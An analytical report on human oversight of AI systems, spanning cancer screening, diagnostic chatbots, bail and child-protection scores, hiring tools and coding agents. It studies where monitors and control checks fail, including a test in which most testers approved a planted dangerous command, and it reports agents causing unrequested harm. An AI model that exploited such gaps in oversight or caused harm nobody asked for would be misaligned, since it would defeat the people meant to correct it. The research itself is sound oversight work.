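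Sensitivity, the share of known cancers caught, was 80.5% with AI support (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). The difference in total cancers is odd, since random assignment should have put about the same number in each group. The most likely explanation is that AI-supported reading found cancers that had not yet come to light in the other group. If the group without AI support also had about 420 cancers, its radiologists caught only 62% of them.

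Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, though. They included 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and in some cases never will. About half of these were high-grade, which makes them more likely to become dangerous. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the MASAI analyses measured breast cancer deaths or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

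### Other ways to divide the same work

MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers together, so their separate effects are unknown. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score, expecting it to make them more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall those with low ones. This is sensible if the score is accurate, because the same faint shadow is much more likely to be cancer in a group where one woman in 14 has it than in a group where one in 5,000 does.

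Independent reading therefore can't explain MASAI's success, but it has worked elsewhere. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD study did not see the AI's result, and that examinations above a set score went to a joint discussion even if the radiologists had seen nothing suspicious. In that study, one radiologist working with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or slightly more, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

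When readers work independently, a programme also needs a rule for disagreements. A meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that replacing one reader with AI changed recalls by amounts ranging from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The extreme results came from studies that counted an examination as suspicious if either the AI or the radiologist did. Under that rule the false alarms of both add up, as they would for any two reviewers who can each object alone.

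A Spanish trial went further than MASAI by having no human read the low-risk images. The abstract on the website of the Institut national du cancer (2026) reports that radiologists' workload fell by 64% and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by almost 15%, which exceeded the trial's limit.

If radiologists in the MASAI trial read 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, they spent about 100 hours on low-risk images (scores of 1 to 7) for every cancer they found in them. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably use those hours elsewhere, as long as it keeps checking how many interval cancers had low scores.

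### A physician approves the advice

Supervising a system that talks to patients is harder, because the physician must judge a whole conversation, not just whether someone needs further tests. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Google's diagnostic system AMIE in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. This version questions patients but may not give them individual advice. A separate AI agent checks each reply and rewrites it if it contains a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. After the conversation, the system drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

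Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career physicians did the same job as the AI under the same rules, and so did a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The supervising physicians did not know whose work they were checking.

The supervisors sent the AI's message in 93% of the scenarios, with or without edits. Across all groups, they thought about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant change. They often added tests or more urgent care, and they shortened the AI's long notes. Invented details were about as common in the AI's notes as misremembered ones were in the human notes. Vedadi and colleagues found that supervisors consistently corrected the AI's invented details, a much better result than in most of the experiments on false output. Having the transcript beside the note probably helped, since supervisors could check each statement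 against it.

They did less well with the diagnoses. Independent raters judged that the supervisors' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits to the early-career physicians' diagnoses improved them in 12. That fits the break-even calculation, since the AI's diagnoses were better to begin with. Another possible reason, according to Vedadi and colleagues, is that unusually good work tends to get worse after almost any change. Extra safety advice, which was the point of many edits, also earned limited credit in the ratings.

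Checking the AI's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The shorter time makes the arrangement attractive even though the supervising physicians did not improve the diagnoses. Their supervision might be more useful if a clinic asked them to concentrate on invented details and missing warnings, and to change a diagnosis only for a specific reason.

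### A physician watches the conversation

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried AMIE with 100 real patients of a Boston clinic, up to five days before their urgent care appointments. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss with their physician. Another physician watched every conversation live through screen sharing and had to stop it if there was a risk of harm, the AI badly upset the patient or the patient wanted to end it. Afterwards, this physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

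The supervisors did not stop any of the conversations, but they commented in three. In one they asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, in another they explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third they corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was upcoming.

These numbers are reassuring about how often the system caused obvious trouble, but they don't measure how well the supervisors would have caught it. Nobody planted errors, and the study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Even with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops among similar patients could be as high as about 3%.

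AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 55. The physician at the appointment was supposed to read the transcript and could have noticed a diagnosis missing from the list. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, these physicians said they had not had a chance to read it. Staff had to email the transcripts, and some arrived too late. The live supervision was reliable because each supervisor had no other work to do, but that also makes it too expensive for routine use.

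### The AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reversed the roles. Its clinicians examine and treat patients, while a language model checks their notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes. The clinician decides how to respond. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that Penda had previously used fixed decision rules, which could not cope with the variety of cases. Penda wanted the new tool to warn clinicians at important moments without causing alert fatigue, where people get so many warnings that they stop reading them.

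The study covered almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Most errors therefore remained, but these reductions are net of any errors that clinicians made by following a bad warning.

The comparison with MASAI depends on what counts as an error. In MASAI, the share of known cancers that radiologists missed fell by about a quarter, from 26% to 20%, but interval cancers fell by only 12%, which may be due to chance. Penda's figures come from physicians' opinions of written records, so they reflect patients' health less directly than either MASAI measure.

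In Penda's arrangement, clinicians form their own view before the AI comments, which protects them from anchoring, and they keep practising the whole task. The percentages don't measure either advantage. The AI also doesn't get tired of checking routine visits. However, it can only check what the clinician has written down, so it may miss a symptom that nobody asked about.

### Prescription renewals in stages

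Utah is trying to reduce human review step by step. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI agent has handled requests to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (Stanford Law School, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The agent may not start new treatments, change existing ones or renew controlled substances.

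Healthesystems reports that for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review the decisions only afterwards. The pilot then moves to its third and last phase.

In the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician, TechTarget reports. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. These were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has started an independent review.

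With 91% agreement, physicians disagreed with about one renewal in 11. If that rate stayed the same and each of the next 1,000 patients made one request, about 65 would receive a renewal that a physician would have questioned. Some of these disagreements may be trivial, such as whether to renew for 60 or 90 days. The state should find out how many are dangerous before it moves to later review. The first 250 patients are too few to show this, because even if none of them had a dangerous renewal, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, or 12 in the next 1,000.

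Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That review addresses concerns about the first phase, but not about the later ones. Stages are a good idea, provided that each one depends on the errors found in the previous one and not just on the number of patients.

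### What screening has that the other tasks lack

The MASAI researchers knew a good deal about the AI's errors before they let it influence screening. In studies of old images, 87 to 90% of the cancers found at screening were in the group with a score of 10, so the researchers knew roughly how risky it was to give the other images only one reader. They could also have halted the trial if the detection rate had dropped to 3 per 1,000 women. Afterwards, they used a cancer registry and two years of follow-up to count missed cancers, so the count did not depend on the radiologists' opinion of their own work.

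AMIE has no comparable score. Brodeur and colleagues found that its confidence rose during a conversation whether or not its diagnoses were right, and that higher confidence was not associated with greater accuracy. A clinic therefore couldn't use AMIE's confidence to decide which transcripts need a second physician.

An image classifier also makes simpler mistakes. It can mark the wrong area or give a cancer a low score, but it can't invent a symptom, misreport an operation or leave a warning out of a letter. Sánchez concludes that AI has improved doctors' work in narrow detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis. The evidence for the second part is one trial with written cases, in which physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But Everett and colleagues found a clear benefit in their trial of a specially instructed version of GPT-4. MASAI is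 still poor evidence that dividing the work would succeed with an agent that writes summaries and sends emails.

Even in screening, the results may not last. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on an AI that has proved safe. Sánchez reports that doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The colonoscopy study had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop. However, MASAI did not test whether radiologists still read as well without the AI.

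These trials provide very little evidence about bias. In MASAI, the catch rate improved by similar amounts across ages and levels of breast density, but the researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. Brodeur and colleagues did, but a quarter of 100 patients is too few to compare how often the system failed Black and white patients. Bias matters particularly when a score determines who gets a second reader. If the AI gave cancers lower scores in one group of women, more of those women would have only one radiologist read their mammograms, and that radiologist would also know that the AI had rated the risk low.

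## Override records from public agencies, courts and recruiters

The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers because a registry later recorded them, whatever the radiologists had decided. Most organisations have only an override record, a log of what the system recommended and what the person decided. These records have a big advantage over experiments because they come from experts with real workloads whose decisions affect real people. But they rarely show what the correct decision was. The best-studied records also come from systems that produce a score or a ranking, so they are useful for studying bias and poor predictions but almost useless for studying hallucination.

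### What an override rate can reveal

If every decision is a yes or a no, an override either corrects an error or creates one. With the system's error rate $e$, the catch rate $c$ and the false override rate $s$, the override rate is

$$o = ec + (1-e)s.$$

Two recruiters can have the same override rate but differ widely in how well they catch errors. Suppose a hiring agent is wrong in 10% of files, and each recruiter overrides 10% of its decisions. If the first overrides exactly the wrong decisions, no errors remain. If the second picks files at random, they correct 10% of the errors but also reverse 10% of the correct decisions, which raises the error rate to 18%.

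A very low override rate is more informative if the organisation knows roughly how often the system is wrong. Staff have to override a decision to catch an error, so the share of errors they catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate ($o/e$). If staff override 1% of decisions and the system is wrong 10% of the time, they catch at most one error in ten.

Staff almost never changed the results of Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people or of VioGén, which Spanish police have used to estimate the risk of further domestic violence. These low override rates don't show how well staff caught errors, because staff may have rightly accepted results that were nearly always correct or missed most of the errors in systems that were often wrong.

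### Outcomes that nobody sees

To judge whether the human or the algorithm was right, an organisation needs to know what happened afterwards, and often it knows this for only some cases. American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, often with the help of an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. If a judge releases someone who is then arrested, the mistake is visible, but there is no way to observe whether a detained defendant would have caused trouble if released.

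McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that lenders have the same problem, which may push people towards harsh decisions because only lenient mistakes are visible. Recruiters are in a similar position because the employer will notice a bad hire, but not a rejected candidate who would have been excellent.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show how much these missing outcomes matter. They studied 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. Their estimate of the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

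Angelova and colleagues could narrow this range because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants with low scores, and 12% of those released miss court or are arrested again. Another judge releases 90%, and 13% of those released do. Extending this trend in a straight line to a release rate of 100% gives about 14% for the whole group, including the people both judges would have detained. The researchers made this kind of estimate from all the judges, at many score cut-offs.

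They then compared each judge $j$ with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}.$$

Here $M_j$ is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the estimated share if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. A positive difference means the judge did worse. The release rates have to be equal because a judge who is stricter than the algorithm will override it often without being worse at judging risk.

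An employer could use the same idea by assigning files to its recruiters at random. It could also interview a small random sample of the candidates it would otherwise reject, to see directly how many were suitable.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. Among the defendants they released, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by deciding their overrides with a coin toss.

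The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar observable characteristics, so a reader could not have told the groups apart from an override log. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

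The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points after they heard the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges didn't react this way. Both groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

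Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would require identifying them. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to do this, even with about 600 cases per judge. Few employers will have that many comparable outcomes for each recruiter.

The judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked no questions during it. A recruiter who reads only an agent's summaries is in much the same position.

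### When the overseer has other aims

Bail judges in that city had one legal goal, to release most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. When experts pursue several goals, it is harder to tell which overrides are mistakes.

Virginia's courts began using risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative to prison or jail. The scores still influenced judges, since defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those just above it. But the overall share of non-violent offenders who were incarcerated didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

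Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so they got higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the scores, young defendants' chance of going to prison or jail rose by 4 points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points if the judges had always followed the recommendations. This leniency looks like error in an override log, but the judges may have understood the risk and decided that a 19-year-old deserved another chance.

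In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the algorithm, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people. Records of outcomes cannot show whether a court should accept that trade-off.

The same freedom let judges treat white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence. An organisation that lets experts override a system for good reasons therefore needs to check whether they apply those reasons equally.

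Self-protection can also affect how often people follow a system. Kentucky's judges already knew whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk before June 2011. That month, a new law recommended that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. McKay reports that just before the law, these defendants made up 90% of cases, but judges released only 32% of them without money bail.

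*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation by itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, even though the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright attributes this to judges expecting to share the blame if they followed the recommendation and something went wrong. If so, override rates may fall without people trusting the system more, because following the recommendation is a safer way to make a decision they already considered reasonable.

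Black defendants in Kentucky benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same scores. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) attributes this mainly to differences between judges, since those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. Stevenson, quoted in The Intercept (2020), explains it differently, saying that judges read "moderate risk" as low for white defendants and as a warning sign for Black ones.

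The two explanations call for different remedies. If judges differ, the state's totals can show a gap even when each judge treats all defendants alike. An employer with several offices would have to compare offices as well as groups of candidates to tell which explanation applied.

### Child protection workers and a faulty score

The strongest evidence that experts can correct a system in ordinary work comes from an accident at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers there had seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of items from public records, when they decided whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. For the highest-risk cases, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

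A technical fault then caused the software to miscalculate some inputs, for example by counting past events as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score in real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 and the correct score was higher, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases. When the score shown was correct or too high, they investigated around 30%. The workers seem to have chosen well, since home visits led to services for the family in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

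The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high, and did so noticeably only at the top of the scale. They still investigated 57% of the cases that the software wrongly flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to close, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. This may be because a needless investigation damages a worker's reputation less than an injury to a child whom nobody visited.

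It is also unclear whether the workers noticed any errors. They heard the call, could look up the original records, and had previously made these decisions without a score. A worker who relied mainly on the call and the records would often have reached the right decision without thinking the score was wrong. They didn't ignore the tool entirely, though, because investigations of the highest-risk cases rose from 58% to 71% after its introduction. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether new staff, who have never worked without the score, would do as well.

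### Racial gaps in the same county

A second group of researchers asked whether the Allegheny workers increased or reduced inequality in the tool's effects. The county later gave the researchers corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents the new results for reports where the workers had a choice.

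| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The workers' decisions were much less unequal than the tool's would have been. But the gap in their decisions was about the same as before the tool was in use, so they seem to have prevented a new disparity without reducing the old one. The rates alone don't show how much of either gap was bias, because they don't show how many children in each group needed an investigation.

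The comparison with the tool alone is also somewhat unfair, because the tool would have sent many more families in both groups to investigation than the workers did. With a limit on the number of investigations, it might have produced a different gap between the groups. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the release rate constant.

The correction reversed one result. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which was better. Accuracy here meant agreement with the outcomes the tool is designed to predict, such as a child's placement in foster care, which an investigation can itself lead to. The workers also told the researchers that they were not trying to predict the same things as the tool.

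### A trial with outcomes for every child

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided the problem of missing outcomes by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their family. In a randomised trial in another American county, teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score for some reported families but not others. The score estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care, and the teams could ignore it.

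Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families and did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, and that they paid more attention to recent changes. For instance, a high score may reflect years of old reports, while the new information is that a violent partner has just moved in.

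In the trial, these workers did better with the tool than without it. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the tool also did better than the tool would have done alone, but this is less certain because the county could not let an algorithm decide by itself.

When the teams had the score, they investigated fewer Black children with low risk scores, without a detectable increase in harm. That is encouraging, but Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The gaps in harm between groups also narrowed, but the change was not statistically significant.

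### Recruiters on a Danish job site

The most recent of these records comes from hiring. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analyses 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI model compared the advertisement with CVs in a database and suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could use or skip the suggestions before searching the database themselves. They usually contacted about 20 people.

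The researchers divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top suggestions, hypothetical) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the suggestions, all candidates | 0.85 |
| – candidates from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – candidates from their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

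The recruiters' selections from the AI's list were more balanced than the top of the list, and their own searches afterwards were even more balanced. The AI may have learned its preference from decisions recruiters made when they could still see candidates' names and photos. The site has since removed these from the search results, so it is unclear how recruiters could have corrected the imbalance on purpose.

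The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 is weaker evidence that the combination is best. Recruiters chose whether to look at the suggestions for each vacancy, based partly on its industry and difficulty, so the two groups of vacancies probably differed to begin with. The comparison between the AI's top suggestions and the recruiters' picks from the same lists is more reliable because it covers the same vacancies. The ratio rose from 0.71 for the AI's top suggestions to 0.79 for the recruiters' picks.

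A more balanced list isn't necessarily more correct, either. The ratio compares women and men in the whole database, including people who aren't qualified for the job. If a month brings many vacancies for electricians, a fair recruiter will contact more men. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired, but more balanced lists got no fewer positive replies from the people contacted. The recruiters therefore don't seem to have improved the balance by contacting unsuitable women.

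The Jobindex recruiters had their own search engine and the Allegheny workers had the call and the original records, so both groups could find information without relying on the AI's selection. The few bail judges who beat the algorithm also seem to have used information it didn't use. A recruiter who oversees an agent in the trainee scheme would have this advantage only if the employer gave them time to open the CVs, search the register or speak to candidates.

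### Do oversight rules ask too much?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require, which makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. Requiring a person to catch mistakes makes a flawed system look legitimate even if that person catches none, so an agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

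The bail records support the first part of this argument. Most judges made the algorithm's decisions worse despite their legal training, full authority and years of practice. The Allegheny records count against a sweeping version of that part, because the hotline workers did compensate for many faulty scores. The second part can hold even if some overseers succeed. An agency could point to Allegheny to defend a system whose staff lack the information and time the hotline workers had.

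In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) accepts much of the criticism of human oversight but does not want to give up on it. Writing about the EU's draft AI Act, he proposes mandatory tests for every high-risk use. The simplest would compare the results under human oversight with the results the system would have produced alone. If people failed to prevent harm or added to it, he argues, the law should limit or prohibit their involvement. The final Act requires that oversight be possible but sets no standard for how well it must work.

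Walter's proposal directly addresses Green's second point, since an agency could no longer use an untested overseer to justify a doubtful system. But the simple comparison needs outcome data that often don't exist. The bail study required random assignment, tens of thousands of cases and a good deal of statistics to get an answer. Seeding errors would be easier for most agencies, although it works only where somebody knows the right answer in advance.

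Walter also wants the tests to include feedback on past decisions. In an online experiment he ran with two colleagues, explaining a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias but did not improve their decisions, while feedback improved both. Bail judges get this kind of feedback only about the people they release, so they may learn to be stricter than necessary.

Another reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give two. A person can be held responsible for a decision, while a computer program cannot, and a person can take individual circumstances into account. They illustrate the second with a teacher who talks to a failing pupil and learns that the pupil has a learning disability or is caring for siblings at home. One could defend the Virginia judges' leniency towards young offenders in the same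 way.

Responsibility is a good reason to involve a person only if that person can influence the result. A recruiter who has to approve 2,000 files in a day can take the blame for a wrongful rejection but could not have prevented it. The employer that set the workload would then escape responsibility, which is close to what Green fears. Corrêa and colleagues find that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. One reason is that it lacks rules on how the organisation as a whole should oversee its systems.

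The possibility of an appeal is probably the better argument for keeping people involved, even where they catch few errors on first review. A rejected candidate who appeals can give the recruiter relevant information the agent didn't have, for example by explaining that a supposed employment gap was parental leave or by sending a certificate the agent failed to find. But candidates can appeal only against errors they know about, and a woman who receives a rejection has no way of knowing that the agent invited men with the same qualifications.

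## How people supervise agents and AI drafts at work

Override records come mostly from systems that give a score or a ranking. Evidence about people who supervise agents or edit AI drafts at work comes from interviews, surveys, usage logs and the public history of software projects. These sources show what people do when nobody is testing them, but they rarely show the errors that nobody noticed. They therefore give a catch rate only where someone planted errors or found the missed ones later.

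### What developers check and what they skip

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked most about reviewing finished code. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, and those who opened its log usually skimmed it. Indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, alerted them to trouble. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

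How closely developers read the agent's code depended on its purpose. One developer working on a large shared system read and approved every line, because colleagues needed to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. This seems a sensible way to divide limited attention, as long as nobody later turns the prototype into the product.

Developers found it hard to review code they hadn't written. One who wanted to change a font size first had to spend quite some time understanding the code. Corrections added to the work, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others. After each correction, a developer has to reread all the code or trust that the agent changed nothing else.

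The developers used four shortcuts to cope:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

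Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That may be right, but interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut lets through. Relying on passed tests may be risky, since people in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of the defects that an automatic check had missed. One interviewed developer would ignore the code altogether if the tests fully captured what the product was supposed to do. The expert would then review the tests, which are usually easier to judge than the code. This approach fails if the agent also writes the tests and nobody reviews them, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may test for the wrong thing.

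Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when their answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the answers are correct, but Shi and colleagues found that errors coincided more often between two language models than between a person and a model.

These developers were heavy users, mostly at well-funded companies, and they gave agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would leave more to review at the end and make it riskier not to watch the agent as it works.

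### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses usage logs from Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Counting a turn as the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping, new users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users around 9%.

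Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving every step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the logs are also consistent with other explanations. Users who approve each action can refuse one, so they have less need to interrupt. Those who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the figures may partly reflect differences between users rather than changes in how they work.

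Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns, though nobody knows how many turns needed it.

People supervised complex work less closely than simple work. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Customers may also review the finished work in ways that aren't logged.

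Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) indicates how much people have to check when they supervise an agent. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. On average, each instruction led to ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take about ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Users whom a model rated as experts, the people best able to check the output, got about 3,200 words per instruction, while novices got about 600.

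The earlier finding that users with subject knowledge succeed more often comes from the same analysis, in which expert sessions reached a confirmed success about twice as often as novice ones. However, the model rated expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it. The rating therefore partly measures oversight, and the result may mean that users who check carefully succeed more often, whatever their background.

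### The permission prompt

In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automatic check called auto mode, which blocks commands that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of the prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans the agent showed them. A plan is easier to judge than a technical command, and people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

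The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless. If 1% of the commands were dangerous, users who refused 3% could have stopped every one. An experiment in the same article is much more informative. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

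Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped six that it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

People were probably less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with no files of their own to lose. Some of the decline over a session may also have occurred because people who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up more of the later responses. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the article doesn't say how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this comparison. Still, people who were five times as careful with their own files would catch only 68%.

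The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to the mode.

In auto mode, the agent goes back to asking a person for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session. People may take a prompt more seriously if they see one only when something is doubtful than if they get frequent routine requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

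### Defects that get past code review

Software projects keep unusually good records of review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents in popular public projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of them and visible human participation in only 16%. Maintainers can read a change without commenting, so people probably looked at more of them than the records show.

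When people do review AI-written code, they seem to spend more effort on it than on code written by people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code. The extra rounds could reflect greater care or more problems to discuss.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for errors in merged changes by tracking later fixes. Of 4,505 merged agent changes, 4.5% were fixed within 30 days. In projects with changes from both agents and people, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39). The 4.5% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all missed defects, because it excludes defects that nobody noticed or that someone fixed after 30 days.

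Reviewers would have had trouble telling which changes would later need a fix, because those changes looked much like the others when they were merged. The one useful sign was the number of commits, the separately saved steps that make up a change. Within a project, changes with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. A team short of time could assign a second reader to changes with many commits.

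Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used the same collection of pull requests but counted changes that someone later undid. For human changes the figure was 11.5% within 90 days. Agents did better or worse depending on the product, and the two studies rank the products very differently:

| Coding agent | Needed a verified fix within 30 days | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
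| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |

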